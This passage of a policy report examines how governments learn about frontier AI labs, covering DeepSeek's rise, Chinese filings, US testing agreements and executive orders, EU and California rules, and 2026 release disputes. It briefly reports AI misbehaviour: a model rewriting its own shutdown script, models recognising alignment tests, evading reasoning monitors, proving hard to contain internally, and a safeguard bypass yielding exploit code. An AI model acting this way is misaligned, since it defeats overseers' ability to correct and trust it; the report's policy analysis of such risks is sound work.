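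DeepSeek may have set up the committee because the April ethics rules require one. If so, the state has already changed how a frontier lab makes decisions without necessarily learning more about its models. 刘 doubts whether companies will stick to policies like DeepSeek's when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### Concern about content and concern about control

After visiting the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, analysts at the Asia Society concluded that Chinese regulators still care mainly about information security and political content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. Several people told the analysts that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving labs less computing power for testing.

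Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference suggests the opposite. He named loss of control as a danger of AI, apparently for the first time in public. In January he had raised similar worries about future technologies in general. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, is cautious about what he meant. Xi also distinguished between risks inherent in AI and secondary ones, which could reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves. But it isn't clear that he shares the worries of foreign researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control.

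Later statements are harder to dismiss. AI Safety in China reported that in September the CAC drew attention to loss of control and to AI's possible role in biological threats. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

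The Asia Society's description was probably accurate for the summer, and it still fits the tests that officials run. The leadership's statements have changed faster than the labs' duties. A few weeks after Xi spoke in July, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, one of the world's best models for finding security flaws. The state is not known to have taken part in the evaluation before the release. Agencies may need more than a few weeks to turn a speech into a procedure, so the GLM-5.3 case doesn't rule out officials stepping in next time.

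Chinese officials will probably ask about hacking first. The Asia Society expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI than to proposals about AI escaping control, and a model like GLM-5.3 could help someone attack Chinese ministries' computers. It is less clear which agency would be responsible for a model that rewrites its own shutdown script. The public learned of DeepSeek's 40% result because the company had paid for the test and Concordia published it.

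## What Beijing knew about DeepSeek before January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within days its free chatbot topped Apple's download charts in China and the United States, and technology shares fell around the world. Because so much has since come out about the company, it is a good test case for what officials know about a lab before it becomes famous.

### A small company on paper

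DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was well known in finance. It managed more than 100 billion yuan by the end of 2021, according to *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, a Reuters profile in Business Recorder. Nye and Sun report that it spent 200 million yuan on computing in 2019 and another 1 billion in 2021, which bought roughly 10,000 advanced chips. In April 2023 it announced on WeChat that it would concentrate its resources on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people.

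Financial regulators were already watching algorithmic trading funds closely. Any regulator who read that announcement knew that a rich fund in Hangzhou wanted to build general AI. But their job was to monitor share trading, and there is no public sign that they passed this on to an office that dealt with AI.

The AI company itself looked tiny in official records. The table combines company and training data from a January 2025 profile of DeepSeek by the research firm Exovera with filing counts from Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which run to April 2025:

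| What an official could count | DeepSeek | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Registered capital of the Hangzhou company | 10 million yuan | About 40 million yuan to rent the chips that trained its V3 model |
| Staff with social insurance at that company | 4 | 139 researchers and engineers reported |
| Filings for generative AI and deep synthesis | 3 | 66 for Alibaba and Ant, 37 for NetEase |
| Chip time to train V3 | 2.8 million hours | About 39.3 million hours for Meta's Llama 3 models |

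An official who ranked AI developers by these numbers would have put DeepSeek near the bottom. Sorting through the filings would hardly have helped, since 971 of the 3,739 products on Trivium China's list were described as "large models".

Affiliated companies probably formally employed the rest of DeepSeek's staff. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek's most important work is done in Beijing, so Hangzhou's registry may have been the wrong place to look for them.

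High-Flyer's trading profits paid for everything DeepSeek did before R1, so no state fund yet had a shareholder's right to see DeepSeek's accounts. Officials could still learn about DeepSeek's work, because the company published a great deal about it.

### Prices, papers and a filing

The CAC probably had a file on DeepSeek by the middle of 2024. The terms of service for DeepSeek's developer platform are dated 15 May (DeepSeek, 2024), so outside programmers could already use its models. A public chatbot in China also needs a filing before launch. If DeepSeek followed the usual procedure, officials had tried its chatbot and knew whether it gave acceptable answers about Chinese politics. They would have tested an earlier model, though. R1 was covered by the same filing, so its release did not necessarily lead to new tests.

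A price war gave officials another reason to notice DeepSeek. In May 2024 the company offered its V2 model for about 1 yuan per million input tokens, far below the usual price, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within weeks. Officials who dealt with those companies could hardly have missed the cuts. People began to call DeepSeek "the Pinduoduo of AI", after the discount shopping app, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*.

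The low price was harder to interpret. DeepSeek might have found a cheaper way to run a large model, or its wealthy owner might have been willing to lose money. An official could tell which only by reading the technical paper, which explained how V2 saved memory and computing, or by asking someone who had read it. CAICT presumably had people who could understand the paper.

The evidence became much stronger at the end of the year. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online in November 2024 and released V3, with its weights and a detailed report, on 26 December. V3 matched leading American models on several tests, though it was trained with about a fourteenth of the chip time Meta had used for Llama 3. A WeChat index of public attention to DeepSeek reached about 60 million two days after the release, according to *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (2025), a handbook from a technology publisher. By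 31 January, after the release of R1, the index had reached 980 million.

Except for the CAC's file, all of this was also available to foreign governments. Chinese officials could anticipate DeepSeek's rise without special powers, provided that someone read technical papers and their superior listened.

### Local officials in Hangzhou

Hangzhou is known for officials who look after local companies. Qian's *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree* describes officials visiting the robot maker Unitree to explain a fast-track patent service and arranging meal deliveries for the games studio Game Science. Officials this involved with a company probably learn a lot about its people and plans.

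*Should Beijing Get Credit for Incubating DeepSeek* (The Diplomat, 2025) argues that local governments nurtured such firms, but neither it nor Qian gives a similar example for DeepSeek. The company had its own money and little need for rent subsidies, and it was one of tens of thousands of tech start-ups in its district. Local officials may have known it only as a hedge fund's side project.

On 28 January, during the New Year holiday, the provincial Party's publicity department published a commentary that called DeepSeek a "dark horse", according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025). The commentary gave $5.576 million as the cost of training R1, but that was DeepSeek's figure for V3, so the department had only a rough grasp of the company eight days after R1's release. Many journalists made the same mistake, however, and the province's science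 officials may have known more than its publicity department.

### Liang's afternoon with the premier

DeepSeek released R1 at around noon on 20 January. That afternoon Liang was in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was collecting comments on his annual work report. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), published by the state broadcaster CGTN, shows him speaking there. Geopolitechs lists nine speakers, including a gymnast, a hospital administrator and an expert on ancient books. Liang was the only one from a company that builds large language models.

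The meeting is the best evidence that Beijing knew about DeepSeek early. The organisers had almost certainly chosen Liang before R1 was public, and they can't have invited him because of the foreign headlines, which came later. Somebody must have put his name forward, most likely because of V3 or the price war.

The premier had good connections in the area. The Jamestown Foundation notes that he was governor of Zhejiang until 2016 and that at the end of 2024 he toured Hangzhou's main technology corridor and a state-backed laboratory there. He may have heard about DeepSeek on that trip, but there is no report that he did.

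The choice of Liang over the heads of Alibaba and Tencent also suggests that whoever made it followed the field closely. In January 2024 the premier had heard from Robin Li of Baidu, which had launched China's first rival to ChatGPT. In January 2026 he heard from Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, which had just listed its shares, as Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports. Both were fairly obvious picks. But when Liang was chosen, he had given only two media interviews about DeepSeek, and his company had deliberately avoided building apps. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) describes DeepSeek as having "flown under the radar domestically" until then.

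But officials may have known that Liang was important without knowing what his next model could do. The official account says only that the speakers discussed the country's development and the draft report. It is unknown whether Liang mentioned R1, or whether any official had tried the finished model before its release.

### What surprised the leadership

The Carnegie Endowment inferred that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised China's leaders because their behavior changed after its release. They had spent two years trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and now they suddenly seemed confident. They invited AI founders to high-level meetings and urged local governments to use AI in more places.

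The "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI throughout the economy, first appeared in the premier's work report in 2024, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. Its prominence in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what officials had known about DeepSeek.

The rush to use DeepSeek's models is better evidence. On 16 February, Shenzhen launched services based on R1 for all of its government agencies, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, a commentary from a Chinese research institute, gives an incomplete count of more than 100 government bodies across China that connected to DeepSeek's models. V3's weights had been free to download since December, but most of these offices apparently became interested only after DeepSeek became famous. But R1 was better than V3 for some tasks, and a few weeks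 is not a long delay for a bureaucracy.

The most likely explanation, though only an inference, is that by early January a few people close to the premier knew that DeepSeek was one of China's best labs, while most agencies had paid it little attention. No public evidence suggests that anyone in government knew how good R1 was before its release or expected it to move stock markets. The leaders may have been surprised mostly by the market reaction, which surprised American investors just as much.

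### More meetings and more pressure

Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs on 17 February. State television and Xinhua named only some of the guests, but the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian said Liang was there, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*. Liang, who had been little known, had now met both of China's top leaders within four weeks.

Liang has been more selective about other invitations, as DeepSeek's absence from the Zhejiang Party secretary's meeting that month suggested. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that when Hangzhou's six best-known start-ups appeared together at the World Internet Conference in November 2025, he was the only founder who sent an employee in his place. Top leaders can evidently get him to attend a meeting, but they would learn little about a training run from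 one speech among many.

Officials also began to treat DeepSeek's staff as a national asset. The Carnegie Endowment notes that provincial authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting them, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after R1 came out, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend even with Huawei engineers in its office, so it went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend to run the finished model. DeepSeek has confirmed only part of this, saying in September 2025 that it was working with Chinese chipmakers on an experimental model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts ‘Sparse Attention’ Next-Generation AI Model* (2025). In February 2026 it reportedly gave Huawei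 and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, early access to V4.

If the Financial Times' account is right, officials probably learned more from the pressure than from the meetings. A lab that can't do what the government wants has to explain why, and the explanation would cover its next model, schedule and computing power. Huawei's engineers would also have seen part of the training, but it is unknown whether they told any official.

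### Why authoritarian governments can know less than they seem to

Political scientists have long argued that the power to punish makes it harder to get honest information. Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler hide their dislike of him, so the more he frightens them, the less he can tell how much support he really has.

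Wintrobe's reasoning about political loyalty also applies to officials and companies. It helps explain why local governments probably report too favourably on their AI companies. A founder who expects success to bring travel limits and instructions about chips has a reason to play down a breakthrough. Agencies also have a reason to keep good information to themselves, because it makes them useful to the leadership.

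*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, examines free media as one possible remedy. In its model, a dictator can't observe how hard bureaucrats work. Free media would expose the bad ones, which lets him reward good work and makes the economy more productive. But citizens read the same news, and may rebel if it shows that he is failing. A ruler with plenty of oil money has less need of competent bureaucrats, so he loses less by censoring the press. In data from many countries, those with more oil tended to have less media freedom, as the model predicts, especially if they weren't democratic.

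China has little oil for its size and needs competent officials, but it still censors political news heavily. It censors technical news about AI much less. DeepSeek's papers and Liang's interviews told officials useful things about the company without giving citizens a reason to rebel. The model implies that Beijing should be better informed about AI research than about corruption in a provincial government, for example. The three economists didn't study AI, so this extends their argument.

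*Juking the Stats?* (2016), by Jeremy Wallace, tested whether Chinese officials distort what they report. It compared provinces' reported economic growth with growth in their electricity use. The two normally move together, but superiors pay much closer attention to economic growth when judging officials. Wallace found that reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by more in years when a province's leadership changed, when good numbers help a career most.

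### The power to compel, visit and watch

A strong reply to all this is that Beijing knows about the problem and doesn't have to believe what it hears. According to a leaked diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) shows how communist governments, including China's, have gathered information through security services, confidential reports by journalists and citizens' complaints. Leaders can compare this information with what officials tell them.

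The state can also inspect a company on site, as it did at Didi. A company that knows this has a reason to answer official questions truthfully the first time.

This reply works best when officials already know which company to ask and what to ask it. The Didi investigation started after a highly visible share listing. With DeepSeek, the difficulty came earlier, in picking it out from the hundreds of companies that claimed to have a large model. Even unlimited inspection powers would not have helped officials who had not thought to inspect DeepSeek.

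### Why AI is hard to measure

Li Keqiang's method required a number that was hard to fake and moved with the economy. For an AI lab, the obvious equivalents are chips and electricity. But DeepSeek did more with less computing, so a planner who tracked the industry by its electricity use would have underrated the most important company.

Test scores are closer to what officials want to know, but labs can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. Officials would need new tests and people able to run them, or would have to wait until the model was public and users had formed an opinion.

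Companies also have reasons to overstate some things and hide others. A lab that wants cheap computing, state customers or a high share price will exaggerate, and so will its local government. The research institute's commentary on government use of DeepSeek criticized some offices for adopting it because others had, and a few for overstating their results. The same lab may want to hide smuggled chips, a planned move abroad or a model so capable that officials might restrict it. Leaders can't correct for this by discounting everything they hear, because a company may have played down the most important news.

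Before R1, DeepSeek had less reason than most labs to exaggerate or hide its abilities. It wasn't asking the state for money, and it wanted researchers everywhere to read its work, so its papers were a fairly accurate guide to what it could do. Since then, founders have seen how quickly Liang's fame led to visits from officials, restrictions on his staff and advice about chips. A lab that wants to avoid this can publish later or leave out details of how it trained a model. Chinese officials would then have to ask for information that DeepSeek used to publish.

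## What the American, British and European governments learn from their developers

No US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about their models. The federal government relies on voluntary testing, requests from the White House and, in one case, an emergency export order. California and the European Union require some reporting. The British government has skilled testers but no legal right to access models. These governments all learn a good deal from what companies publish too, much as Chinese officials could learn about DeepSeek from its papers.

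### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

The United States once had a federal reporting rule. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) used a Cold War law on defence production to require information from any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that China's draft export rules also use. The company had to report the training it was doing or planning, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it cause harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

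On paper this covered capabilities, computing power and plans, and it applied during training, long before the CAC sees a Chinese chatbot. It may have yielded little in practice. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and few if any public models had reached the threshold by then. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters describes as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation.

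### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). The agreements are voluntary, so a company could presumably decline to submit a model.

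CAISI's standing in the government was shaky that spring. A source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) said CAISI had to take down its announcement of the new agreements while the White House worked on an executive order. The order, signed on 2 June, did not mention CAISI.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying and codebreaking agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking skill. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also ask officials to assess a model that is still under development. The order rules out any compulsory licence, and its benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

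Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company can decline to hand over its model but can't stop the NSA from assessing it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The NSA can test a released model as any customer can, but it would normally need the company's help to test an unreleased one, which limits how much visibility these assessments give the government.

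The details of the voluntary system are mostly secret. The White House finished the framework in August and had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the government's review. The framework excludes open models, so an American company could release the weights of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without this review.

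### Two releases in June 2026

Ten days after the June order, the government forced a company to withdraw a model. Two weeks later, the White House asked another company to delay one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI starts previewing GPT-5.6 to the government |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order on voluntary access |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
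| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns senior officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | Some American organisations get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

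Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer and went only to organisations using it to defend their software.

The American government knew a lot about Fable 5 before it came out. In the preceding weeks, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had also been talking to two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies since about late April. Officials must have known that the model was unusually good at hacking.

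Officials apparently did not know about one way around those defences. Amazon's researchers found it, and Jassy told the administration two days after the launch, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it was well placed to notice a problem. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials got the warning because they had asked. But Nolan could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request.

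The government and Anthropic also disagree about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

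Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report with the government. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

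Anthropic stands to benefit from this version of events, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of already using the technique, though it was unclear why. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, CAISI could have run it in a day or two and told the Commerce Department that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It is not publicly known whether the department asked CAISI before acting. CAISI is part of the department, so information would cross fewer institutional boundaries than it would between the CAC and China's Ministry of State Security.

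The American government learned about GPT-5.6 directly from its developer, OpenAI. For about a month, the company had shown officials what the model could do, including at meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House in early June. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June because he wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. This suggests that even Lutnick, who is in charge of CAISI, did not fully know which parts of the government had tested it.

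The government approved each of the roughly 20 companies in the preview, so officials also learned who the first customers were. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default." CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a source described the result as a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted."

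Both companies' cooperation was legally voluntary, but they had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Hogue-Spears argues in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Washington makes requests first and uses export powers when they fail. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic supports this reading. According to DW, citing Reuters, he lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity to the government, but kept the option of reimposing them.

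This pressure could make companies less open with the government about their models, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the June order. Chinese founders have had a similar incentive since DeepSeek's rise. So far Anthropic has publicly promised more openness, including earlier access to its models and safeguards, though no company would announce what it had decided to withhold.

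In October the administration added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force's job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). When it started work, it told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), and it has since given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. These auditors could check what companies tell the government, which no federal body now does routinely. But because the companies will hire them, they may face the same conflict of interest as the agencies that Chinese developers hire for their filings.

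### Duties in law

The compulsory rules are in state and European law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant to internal use. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state summaries of its own assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

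The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The law doesn't give the office a right to test the model, so it has to rely on the company's account. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a developer of this size, but roughly 70 times China's maximum fine for a false algorithm filing.

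SB 53's threshold may also miss strong models. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models fell below it, though some may still qualify because the law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run. A lab could still build one of the world's best models without having to give California a summary of it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

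The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission's AI Office could hear about a model while it is still in training. No other compulsory rule in force in the West gives a government notice this early.

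The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds a detailed model report. The developer normally sends this report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. It describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

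| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| What the state receives | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | Notification, model reports, incident reports |
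| Which office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Can the office test the model? | No | No | Yes |

The European rules are weaker on models that never reach customers. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used only for a company's internal processes doesn't count as being on the market, with some exceptions. China's generative AI rules exclude internal use too.

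*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) includes a table that rates review before release as "enforced" in China and "phasing in" in the United States and the EU. The ratings are a fair comparison of legal force, but they are little guide to what each government learns. A Chinese filing has to pass tests of political content and discrimination, whereas a European model report covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. EU officials could therefore learn more about a model's dangers from a report than Chinese officials learn from a filing that took months to approve.

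### Britain's testers

The British government has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute gets models through agreements with the companies, sometimes before release and with safeguards off. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a test of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had not yet released. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. As with Kimi K2.6, this makes test scores a less reliable guide for any government. Anthropic also reported that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, but the institute's figure came from a separate test.

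The institute can also check a company's own risk rating. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. No Chinese state body is publicly known to have checked a developer's rating this way.

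Britain's access depends on the goodwill of mostly American companies. The Commerce Department's June order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no public exception for British officials. The American government could evidently interrupt the institute's work without intending to.

### What companies publish

With each major model, leading American developers usually publish a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities, safeguards and test results. The cards sometimes include unfavourable results. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, got better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. But a card covers a model only at release, and the company chooses most of the tests.

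Securities filings are another source. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Like MiniMax's notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, such a filing is more trustworthy than a blog post. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, because engineers using an AI assistant may simply write longer programs.

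Two other publications deal more directly with how much research the models do:

| Company and measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Anthropic's from a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. The percentages aren't comparable. OpenAI measures the share of staff-assigned tasks that agents completed, which ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. Anthropic uses ratings from its own models to estimate who led the work, which people still supervised. Each company chose its own measure and could drop it next year.

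Any government can now follow roughly how fast AI is taking over research at two leading labs. Chinese labs have published less about this. Leiphone's account of Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek describes impressive individual systems but doesn't give the share of research that AI does at any of the three.

Chinese labs are more open about how they build their models. DeepSeek, for example, published the figures needed to estimate V3's training compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the equivalent numbers for their main models secret. Open weights also let CAISI test several DeepSeek models without asking the company, and it published the results in September 2025. American officials may therefore understand the design of DeepSeek's models better than Claude's, but know more about how Claude behaves in safety tests.

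Governments learn from a company's publications only what the company chooses to reveal. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that Chinese labs may well "have things privately that are really, really good." American labs may also have strong work they haven't published.

### Models that stay inside the labs

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders, and the companies didn't publish test results that would show how much more powerful the internal models are.

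Most of the arrangements described here would also not cover a model that its developer never releases. The June order's 30-day access period comes before a planned release, and developers publish system cards with their products. European notification might cover the model, depending on what the company does with it. California should receive a summary of the risks if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, though the summary may be short. Federal officials can ask to see the model, and after June a company might hesitate to refuse, but the officials would first have to know that it exists.

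Governments also need enough people to test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the rule's effect would be limited by CAISI's capacity. With too few testers, CAISI would have a legal right to evaluate every model, but developers could release many of them unevaluated after a short wait.

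Companies help to fill the gap. Anthropic has promised government evaluators a large allocation of computing power, as well as technical staff to work beside them, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington for the GPT-5.6 tests. This help probably improves the tests, since the people who built a model know it best, but it also makes the government's testers dependent on the companies they are testing.

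### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei proposed a more direct solution in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab could see a model during training and internal use, and ask the engineers about it informally.

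According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. The objection has some force, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford risk assessments and evaluators more easily than a new rival can. Anthropic would also have a head start because it already works with government testers.

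But the plan would also expose Anthropic's own research to officials and slow its work on new models. Congress could limit the harm to small rivals by applying the rules only to the few companies with the most capable models. Even if the rules favoured the biggest labs, the government would learn more about those labs than it does now. Sacks's objection is mainly about who would profit, so it doesn't settle whether evaluators would improve visibility.

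By early December, Congress had three serious bills to consider, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to check models, so officials would learn about labs mostly through those organisations. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI's success rate on research tasks doubled in seven months, so the first evaluators could find the labs working very differently from today.
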